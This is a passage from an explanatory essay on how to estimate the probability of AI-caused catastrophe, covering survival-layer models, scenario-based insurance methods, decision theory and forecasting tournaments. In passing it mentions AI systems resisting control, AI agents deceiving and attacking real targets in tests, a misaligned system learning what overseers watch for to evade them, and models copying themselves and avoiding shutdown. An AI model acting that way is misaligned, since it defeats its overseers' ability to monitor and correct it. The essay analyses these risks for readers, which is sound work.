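| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each layer's chance of working differ only ninefold. The paper applies this ratio to survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Ranges multiply too, so someone who gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working gets a probability of destruction between about 32 and 81 per cent. The paper gives the lower figure as 24 per cent, which seems to be a mistake.

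Cappelen and colleagues think that strong optimism is unreasonable, because each layer of protection faces its own difficulty. Progress in AI has been rapid and well funded, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist control, which makes alignment difficult, and oversight depends on people and switches that can fail. They conclude that the chance of humanity's destruction is at least 5 per cent. If a technical plateau and a ban together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75 per cent chance of working to keep the chance of destruction below 5 per cent.

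The arithmetic is correct, but the 80 per cent and the other inputs are credences, because no layer has a reference class or a tested model. The closest thing to a reference class is the history of accidents that turned people against a technology, such as the Hindenburg airship fire and the nuclear disasters. Cappelen and colleagues admit that none of these accidents has shaped a technology for a thousand years, and their time frame is a few thousand.

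The length of the period also affects the estimate. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, independent from one year to the next, adds up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. An estimate for a few thousand years is therefore hard to compare with one for this century.

Other models have the same weakness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's earlier estimate also multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, though his steps lead towards disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities too, and calls finding values for them "a daunting task". It offers illustrative scenarios based on experts' guesses and does not predict which is right.

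### What does "I have no idea" imply?

Someone who has no idea whether each safeguard will work might give each a 50 per cent chance, which can seem neutral. This follows what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely if no evidence favours one over another. On that reasoning, complete ignorance implies a figure of 6.25 per cent.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, argues that ignorance implies a higher figure once people notice how the layers are related. If AI becomes very powerful, the best way to oversee it may be to use other AI, and that works only if the other AI is aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50 per cent chance of working, divided equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, the methods that need it are useless, so only 25 per cent remains. Oversight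 now fails 75 per cent of the time, and the total becomes:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

That is one and a half times 6.25 per cent, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly a third. He then adds a third kind of oversight, crudely banning powerful AI altogether, which is unavailable if the ban has already failed. Dividing the 50 per cent in three leaves only a sixth for oversight and raises the chance of destruction to about 10.4 per cent.

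Grossi's assumption that aligned AI would make oversight certain is too strong for his own result. It would make oversight through aligned AI exactly as likely as alignment, at 50 per cent. If that were only half of oversight's total chance, the total would be 100 per cent and oversight could never fail. His calculation works if aligned AI makes that kind of oversight possible but doesn't guarantee it.

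Cappelen and colleagues could also reply that they already ask for the chance that oversight works after everything else has failed, so an answer of 50 per cent takes the connection into account. Grossi accepts that their formula is correct but objects to the claim that 50 per cent is the natural answer for someone who knows nothing. He grants in a footnote that the principle of indifference is controversial.

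Even if the layers were unrelated, the probability of destruction would depend on how the possibilities are divided. The model has five possible outcomes, because humanity is either saved by one of four layers or destroyed. Someone indifferent between the five gives each 20 per cent. If each layer instead has an even chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the probabilities are 50 per cent for a technical plateau, 25 for a ban, 12.5 for alignment, and 6.25 each for oversight and destruction. A technical plateau is then eight times as likely as successful oversight only because it comes first. Someone who considers only two outcomes, survival and destruction, gives destruction 50 per cent.

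These people have the same evidence about AI and all follow a rule that sounds fair, but they get 6.25, 20 and 50 per cent because they divided the question differently. So ignorance alone doesn't imply the figure of 6.25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues offer it as an example. They base their case for a significant danger on their objections to each safeguard, and those objections remain open to debate however one divides the question.

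### Outcomes missing from the list

All these calculations assume the list of survival stories is complete. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, and suggest adding "other survival stories" as another layer. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all. Grossi uses the catch-all to illustrate state-space uncertainty, and asks what probability it should have.

If the catch-all has a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25 to 3.125 per cent. If it instead contains four separate survival stories, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39 per cent. Nobody knows how many stories the catch-all contains, and the history of technology suggests that people are bad at guessing. Grossi mentions that Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephony.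 He concludes that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a probability or even a range, and that the same is probably true of destruction.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Another way to survive can only lower the chance of destruction, so if a person accepts the original four figures, that chance is still at most 6.25 per cent. Grossi's better point is that unknown survival stories may affect the known ones, so the four figures may have to change.

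The list may also omit ways for humanity to be destroyed, and adding them would raise the figure. In the model, a technical plateau saves humanity, but Kasirzadeh's slow social damage doesn't require extremely powerful AI, so a civilization could reach the plateau and still collapse from the combined effects of ordinary systems. Cappelen and colleagues could count those systems as "extremely powerful" because of their combined effects, but then a technical plateau would be much harder to reach than their description suggests. Since the list may omit both ways to survive and ways to be destroyed, nobody can say whether completing it would raise or lower the figure.

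Grossi's other concern is option uncertainty, or uncertainty about what an action will lead to. In the model, a ban either works or fails, and if it fails, safety depends on the next layer. Grossi imagines an AI accident that frightens people into attempting a ban. Research loses funding, but AI slowly becomes powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself. Because people stopped studying AI, their methods of control are out of date, and oversight is less likely to work than if nobody had attempted the ban. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research and left the world with older and less safe reactors.

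The effect can also run the other way. Cappelen and colleagues describe a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. The formula can handle either story, since each probability already depends on what came before. But the right probability for oversight then depends on whether people attempted a ban and how, and those choices may depend on how dangerous people believe AI to be. Unlike the odds on a roulette wheel, the probability of catastrophe could therefore change when somebody publishes an estimate of it.

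### Adding imagined disasters to the record

Carpenter and colleagues want to shorten the list of catastrophes nobody has thought of, rather than assign a single number to all of them. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Events can move towards observation but never back, as human flight did when people first achieved what they had only imagined. AISI's July tests moved deception by AI agents in pursuit of a goal in that direction, since AISI says such deception had until recently been largely theoretical.

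An analyst who relies only on observed events will have what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall only as high as the worst known flood.

American terrorism insurance already works around it to some extent. The government sends insurers a detailed account of an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. One such account describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the date, the hour and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

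1. An agency writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for the kinds of event that have really happened.
4. The agency adds the estimates together, publishes the result and writes a new scenario.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Over a period t, a random number of catastrophes N(t) occurs, and each causes a random loss Z. The total loss is their sum:

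X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average, and each one costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For example, if underwriters think a scenario would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, it adds $500 million a year to the estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but has a probability π of noticing an imagined danger. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from theirs by (π − 1) × λ × ξ, so it is lower whenever π is below 1. With a 40 per cent chance of noticing the scenario above, the analyst's estimate is $300 million a year too low. An analyst who uses only past events has a π of zero, so that estimate is $500 million a year too low. Both analysts also understate the spread of possible losses.

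This result is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison takes the underwriters' estimate as the standard, and anyone who leaves out part of that estimate must arrive at a lower figure. The result would show that scenarios bring people closer to the truth only if the underwriters were about right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in estimating the size of losses but assume that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. They also admit that estimates of a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be checked against reality.

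They do address the danger that frightening scenarios will lead to inflated estimates. They want underwriters to estimate the probabilities, because scenario writers may be drawn to the dramatic. An underwriter who didn't write a scenario has less reason to defend it and can give it a probability close to zero. In their mathematics, this corrects the estimate if the underwriters' errors shrink quickly enough as the imagined disaster grows. That condition is demanding, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

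The method can be useful even if its probabilities are inaccurate, because a detailed scenario shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. The example suggests monitoring laboratory supplies and watching for such requests to AI systems. Both might be worth doing whether the chance of the attack is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

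Writing a scenario for a harm moves it from state-space uncertainty to Knightian uncertainty, but doesn't make its probability calculable. The underwriter's figure for the subway attack is a credence, perhaps a well-informed one.

The model also leaves out much of what makes AI hard to assess. It assumes that catastrophes occur independently, although one new hacking technique can set off a series of attacks and a failed power grid can bring down banks. It excludes slowly changing risks by design, so it would miss most of the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes. Its rule for when to stop writing scenarios depends on how much the next one is likely to reveal, which has to be estimated before anyone has imagined that scenario.

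Carpenter and colleagues accept that some catastrophes will stay unimagined however many rounds people complete. They also warn that professional scenario writers may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. Publishing AI scenarios could itself do harm, because a misaligned system might learn what its overseers are watching for and do something else. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although secrecy would make it harder for underwriters to compare and combine their estimates.

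## Can a rational person always assign a probability anyway?

An underwriter who prices an attack that has never happened is reporting a credence, or degree of belief, and so is anyone who estimates the chance that oversight of AI will fail. Many economists and statisticians consider such numbers as legitimate as any other probability. They hold that a rational person has a credence for every event, which would mean that no event is uncertain in Knight's sense.

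### How bets reveal a credence

This view began with the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in 1926 that one can measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out similar ideas independently, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage built them into a general theory of rational choice.

Suppose a shopkeeper says she has no idea whether the mayor will win the next election. A researcher offers her a choice between $100 if the mayor wins and $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 50 of them red. If she prefers the bag, the researcher replaces some of the red balls with white ones. If she prefers to bet on the mayor, the researcher adds red balls in place of white ones. They repeat this until she no longer cares which bet she gets. If that happens when 30 balls are red, her credence that the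 mayor will win is 30 per cent, even though she has looked at no polls and said she had no idea. The researcher could use the same procedure to find her credence that an AI disaster will kill a million people before 2050.

A person's credences also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a man has a credence of 60 per cent that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent that it will stay dry. He regards $60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and for one that pays $100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for $120. Exactly one of them pays out, so he loses $20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 40 per cent, he would sell the bookmaker both tickets for $80, pay out $100 on one of them, and again lose $20. He avoids a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 100 per cent.

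A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti showed that a bookmaker can make one against anyone whose fair prices for bets break the rules of probability, and later mathematicians proved that people who follow the rules can't have a Dutch book made against them.

The argument assumes that the man has a single fair price at which he would either buy or sell. Many people have no such price. Someone who would pay at most $30 for either ticket, and would sell one for no less than $70, faces no sure loss but has not revealed a credence. Savage dealt with this by adopting an axiom that, given any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is indifferent. The axiom rules out being undecided, and much of the later disagreement is about whether a rational person can be.

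Another of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect which option a person prefers. For example, if two insurance policies pay the same amount after a flood, the size of that payment should not affect a customer's choice between them. Savage proved that people who follow all his axioms choose as if they assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, and always took the option with the highest expected value.

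The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1976, writing, "I do not believe it is valid". Following Savage, he thought that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes the passage in *‘We simply do not know’*.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices that don't fit this picture. He asked people to imagine an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. They bet on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

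| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Very often, people choose red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both times they take the bet whose chance they know, which is one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". Yet no probabilities R, B and Y for the three colours fit both choices:

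1. Every bet has the same prize, so someone with definite probabilities takes the bet that is more likely to win.
2. Choosing red over black therefore means R > B.
3. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means B + Y > R + Y.
4. Subtracting Y from both sides gives B > R, which contradicts R > B.

A larger prize or a dislike of gambling would not remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two possible payoffs. People who choose this way also violate the sure-thing principle. By that principle, a yellow ball should not affect either choice, because it loses under both of the first two bets and wins under both of the others.

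Ellsberg found a similar pattern with two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and one with an unknown mixture. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the known urn. Knight's own urn example implied that people would find the two urns equally attractive, because they would have to treat red and black as equally likely in both.

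If we inferred credences from these choices, red and black from the unknown urn would each get less than 50 per cent, so they would add up to less than 100 per cent, like the credences of the man who sold both weather tickets. But Ellsberg's subjects have not offered to sell anything at prices matching those credences, so a bookmaker can't exploit them in the same way.

### Mistakes or caution?

Some people keep to Savage's axioms, and others feel guilty when they see they have broken them. Ellsberg was more interested in people who understood the conflict and still wanted to keep their choices. Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg admitted he was reluctant to try again. His evidence was informal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many subjects in later experiments made the same choices, although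 some experiments suggest the pattern is less common than usually thought.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as the probability it suggests. He called information "ambiguous" when it is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. In his model, people value a bet by taking a weighted average of the payoff they expect on their best guess and the worst payoff they could reasonably expect. Suppose a woman's best guess is that black and yellow balls are equally common, but she trusts it so little that she gives it a weight of only one quarter. The bet on red is worth $33 to her. The bet on black is worth $33 on her best guess and nothing in the worst case, so she values it at about $8. She values "red or yellow" at about $42 and "black or yellow" at about $67. She therefore makes the usual pair of choices, which anyone who knows her rule can predict.

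A follower of Savage would object that someone who gives extra weight to the worst case is counting it twice, because her best guess already includes it. Ellsberg imagines her answering that she would rely on her best guess if she were playing for pennies, but that when a lot is at stake she also wants to know how badly she might do. That is a reasonable concern, whether or not it belongs in a theory of perfect rationality.

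There are better grounds for suspecting that people in the experiments are making a mistake. According to the encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people bring a habit of suspicion from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet may have rigged it. This habit misleads them if the experimenter filled the urn beforehand and uses the same urn for both choices, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones.

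Ellsberg also noted that people who were free to choose their colour could do so by tossing a coin. With two urns, that gives them a 50 per cent chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains, so they would gain nothing by paying extra for the known one. But this works only with two opposite bets that have the same prize, and a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system has no such pair.

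### Do regulators face real uncertainty?

Sunstein defends Knight against Friedman. He agrees that an observer can infer probabilities from people's choices, but says the same is true of his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers. It doesn't follow that the dogs, or their owner, know the chance of an accident. Knight's distinction concerned objective probabilities, so in Sunstein's view Friedman's point doesn't refute it. Sunstein also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it.

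He treats AI the same way. He asks whether the probability that it will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. People who rely on frequencies can't answer, and he doubts that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have any better basis for an answer.

However, Sunstein thinks that regulators seldom face pure Knightian uncertainty. They may be able to say that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent, but not where in that range it lies. He calls this bounded uncertainty. The narrower the range, the closer the regulator is to facing risk in the strict sense, where the probability is known.

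Friedman's side can reply that a regulator has to decide anyway. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. An official who weighs expected costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 1 per cent, and might as well admit it so that others can object. This is a good reason to ask officials for numbers. But the decision shows what the official believes only if the official does weigh expected costs. Ellsberg's subjects also make definite choices, and no single probability for black is consistent with those choices.

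### A matter of degree

Another objection to Knight's distinction is that no sharp line separates risk from uncertainty. *Risk and uncertainty: A false dichotomy?*, an online essay, argues that such a line would require either probabilities that people know with complete certainty or probabilities they know nothing about. A die that everyone considers fair may be slightly worn, so even its one-in-six probability is open to some doubt. And people know something about the death toll of a virus that doesn't exist yet, since the toll is far more likely to be under a million than over a trillion.

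If every probability has at least a little support, discarding the weakly supported ones wastes information. The essay quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares doing so to a pilot with poor eyesight closing her eyes.

It is hard to deny that uncertainty comes in degrees, and both Knight and Sunstein accept this. But Knightian uncertainty requires only the lack of a sound basis for a number, not complete ignorance. For example, being sure that a virus won't kill a trillion people doesn't help anyone decide whether the chance of a million deaths is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

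Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, makes a more practical case for giving numbers to events that happen only once. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Mars by 2050, but would have to use the same words for Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 per cent chance than for a 25 per cent chance, and "unlikely" covers both. Alexander answers the charge of false precision by noting that practised forecasters are often well calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of the things they call 20 per cent likely happen. This shows that a probability can be useful even when it isn't based on an observed frequency, although the forecasters' record comes from questions whose outcomes are now known.

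Alexander also denies that a probability has to show how much the person giving it knows. He would give 50 per cent to heads on a fair coin, on a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and on an unidentified process with two possible outcomes. Anyone can ask separately how much evidence supports the number. Bayesians can express the difference more exactly by stating how new evidence would change the number. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50 per cent if the coin is certainly fair, but 11 in 12, or about 92 per cent, if every possible bias was equally likely at the start.

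He is less convincing when he writes that somebody who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50 per cent. As with the four safeguards against AI, the probability depends on how one divides the possibilities. But he adds that nobody is in that position, because people know, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

### Imprecise probability

Someone who thinks a single probability is too exact, but that giving none is unhelpful, can use a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person's beliefs to a committee whose members each have exact and coherent credences. For Ellsberg's urn, every member assigns red a probability of one third. Their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds, and each member assigns the remainder to yellow. Each member updates separately on new evidence. Unlike Savage's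 theory, this approach allows a person to be undecided between two bets.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against the idea that evidence can be too unspecific to support an exact probability, but first gives an example that shows its appeal. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems arbitrary to put the chance that the next thing is toothpaste at 54 per cent rather than 18 or 91, and more computing power would not help anyone choose.

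Treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve this, as Chandler explains in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. His argument is mathematical, but a simple example shows the difficulty. A driver covers 100 kilometres in between one and two hours. If all journey times are equally likely, there is a one in three chance that her average speed was above 75 kilometres an hour. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance is one in two. Someone who knows only the distance and the range of times has no reason to treat times rather than speeds as equally likely, and so no reason to prefer either answer.

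Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person has exact credences. He imagines two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A bookmaker offers a woman bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. She cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and won't change her mind about H in between. If she accepts both, she gains $5 whatever happens. If her credence in H is p, the bets have these expected values:

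A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60 per cent, and bet B if p is above 40 per cent. Every possible p meets at least one of those conditions, so with an exact credence she always accepts at least one bet. If her credence instead ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 to her, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she may refuse any bet that has a negative expected value at some probability in her range, she may refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5. Elga finds it absurd to call refusing both rational.

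She could avoid this by using the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent, to decide her bets. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and it would be odd for evidence that can't justify an exact credence to justify an exact price. She might also feel bound to accept bet B because she has refused bet A. Elga rejects this too, because once she has refused A, the money at stake in B is the same as if nobody had ever offered her A, and money is all she cares about.

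Elga later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not work against one rule, which is to judge each option by its lowest expected value while also looking ahead to later choices. If the woman follows this rule, she can foresee that refusing A would lead her to refuse B as well, because B's lowest expected value is below zero, and she would end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will accept B to make sure of the $5. She therefore accepts both. A drawback of the rule is that it sometimes tells people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

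Chandler adds that Elga gives no independent argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and only invites readers to agree. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele also think that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Elga's objection therefore shows how imprecise probability can be used carelessly, but doesn't refute it. A ministry might use the low end of a probability range to reject an AI safety programme and the high end to reject the AI system that the programme would have made safe. Whatever the true probability, the ministry could end up worse off than if it had accepted both.

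### What each view implies for p(doom)

For a follower of Savage, a p(doom) of 10 per cent is a fact about the person who holds it. A simple bet can't measure it, since nobody could collect after human extinction. A pessimist could instead take $100 now and agree to repay more if humanity still exists in fifty years. Leaving interest aside, the fair repayment is about $101 for someone whose p(doom) over that period is 1 per cent, and $125 for someone at 20 per cent. Over fifty years, the difference is less than half a percentage point of interest a year, so the terms a pessimist accepted would depend more on their finances than on their p(doom).

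The rules of coherence can still expose some errors. Someone who gives extinction from AI a probability of 10 per cent and any AI catastrophe a probability of 5 per cent has made a mistake, because extinction is a catastrophe. But one person at 0.1 per cent and another at 90 per cent can both be coherent. Being coherent doesn't make either estimate accurate, and nobody else has to agree with it. Even Elga allows that the same evidence might support more than one exact credence.

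Other people need a further reason to take someone's p(doom) seriously, such as good arguments or a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. Alexander compares quoting a knowledgeable scientist's p(doom) to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that an expert found some arguments persuasive, and can then read them. The comparison is weaker when experts disagree, because the listener then learns that different experts were persuaded by arguments for very different numbers.

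On Sunstein's view, officials can ask experts for their p(doom) but should not treat the answers as measurements, although they may learn enough to set bounds on the probability. Someone who thinks risk and uncertainty lie on a continuum would use the number, but would remember how little evidence supports it and expect to revise it often.

A defender of imprecise probability might report a p(doom) of 1 to 30 per cent. Someone who weighs expected costs can use that range to decide on some precautions that would remove the danger completely. A precaution that costs half a per cent of what a catastrophe would destroy is worth taking at every probability in the range, and one that costs 40 per cent is not worth taking at any of them. One that costs 10 per cent is worth taking only if the probability is above 10 per cent. The range includes probabilities above and below that figure, so the decision-maker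 needs a further rule for choosing.

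## What have experts and forecasters estimated, and how accurate have they been?

Many people who have spent months on the question would put their p(doom) below 1 per cent. In the most elaborate attempt to collect such estimates, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Three quarters of the experienced forecasters who took part put it at 1 per cent or less.

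### The 2022 tournament

These numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the organizers wanted to compare two groups with different grounds for predicting the future. These were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

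Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its design in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants first made forecasts in private, then argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organizers paid prizes to those whose teammates found their comments most useful.

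The organizers couldn't easily reward forecasters now for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer they get. This encourages honest work, assuming that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way to predict one another's answers.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

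| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. People sometimes misquote these figures as the estimates for AI, as Karger himself does at one point in the interview.

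The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38 per cent against 0.074). When the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates.

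The experts were not a random sample of their professions. According to reader comments on the announcement that cite the full report, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The comments also note that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The expert median therefore reflects the views of experts who volunteered for months of debate about existential risk and did not drop out.

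Forecasters who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of danger. Among the best fifth at this, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for the five AI experts. The low estimates deserve more weight if this skill goes with accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows whether it does. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

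The debate changed the forecasts little. In their first, private forecasts, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5 per cent, and the AI experts' was 6 per cent. The final medians were 0.38 and 3 per cent. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, because AI safety was getting more news coverage at the time.

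In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest why participants may have failed to change one another's minds. People look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. The failure would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. As one would expect if this explanation were true, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. The pattern doesn't show that their long-range forecasts are wrong, since someone could reasonably expect a few quiet years followed by a disaster.

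### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people it had chosen because they disagreed. It recruited eleven "concerned" participants, all experts, through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

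At the start of the study, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.10 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The study's abstract gives the final figures, while Karger quotes the starting ones in his interview. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so partly because of a change outside the study, saying that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

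These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's, because "existential catastrophe" here included a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy at a small fraction of today's size, for at least a million years. The institute also chose participants for their disagreement, so the medians do not represent experts or forecasters in general.

Each group in the study could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why they disagree. The organizers then asked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between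 a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

That average obscures how much the sceptics' estimate could change. They gave such a finding only about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. They generally distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the world. The unauthorized attacks on real targets during AISI's tests in July 2026 demonstrated a related kind of behaviour, though AISI was not testing whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown.

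Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned participants 88 per cent. The groups also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent respectively, to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. They disagreed largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

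The two groups disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the observation that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both observations are true, and eight weeks of discussion did not settle which is the better guide to AI. The disagreement may matter less for policy than the gap between the estimates suggests. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity dies.

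### Surveys of experts

Polls include more people than tournaments but require less from each participant. The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 responded, and the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. That is not far from the tournament's 3 per cent for AI experts, but the survey covered a broader outcome and its respondents did not have to defend their answers.

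Critics object that such surveys suffer from non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. A researcher who worries about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it than one who finds the subject silly. A bigger sample does not fix this, because worried researchers would still be overrepresented.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also planned to question a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress, which would show how their views change. But agreement about progress would be weak evidence about the danger. The 22 participants in the earlier study agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, but still disagreed about whether it would be disastrous by then.

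### How the wording changes the answer

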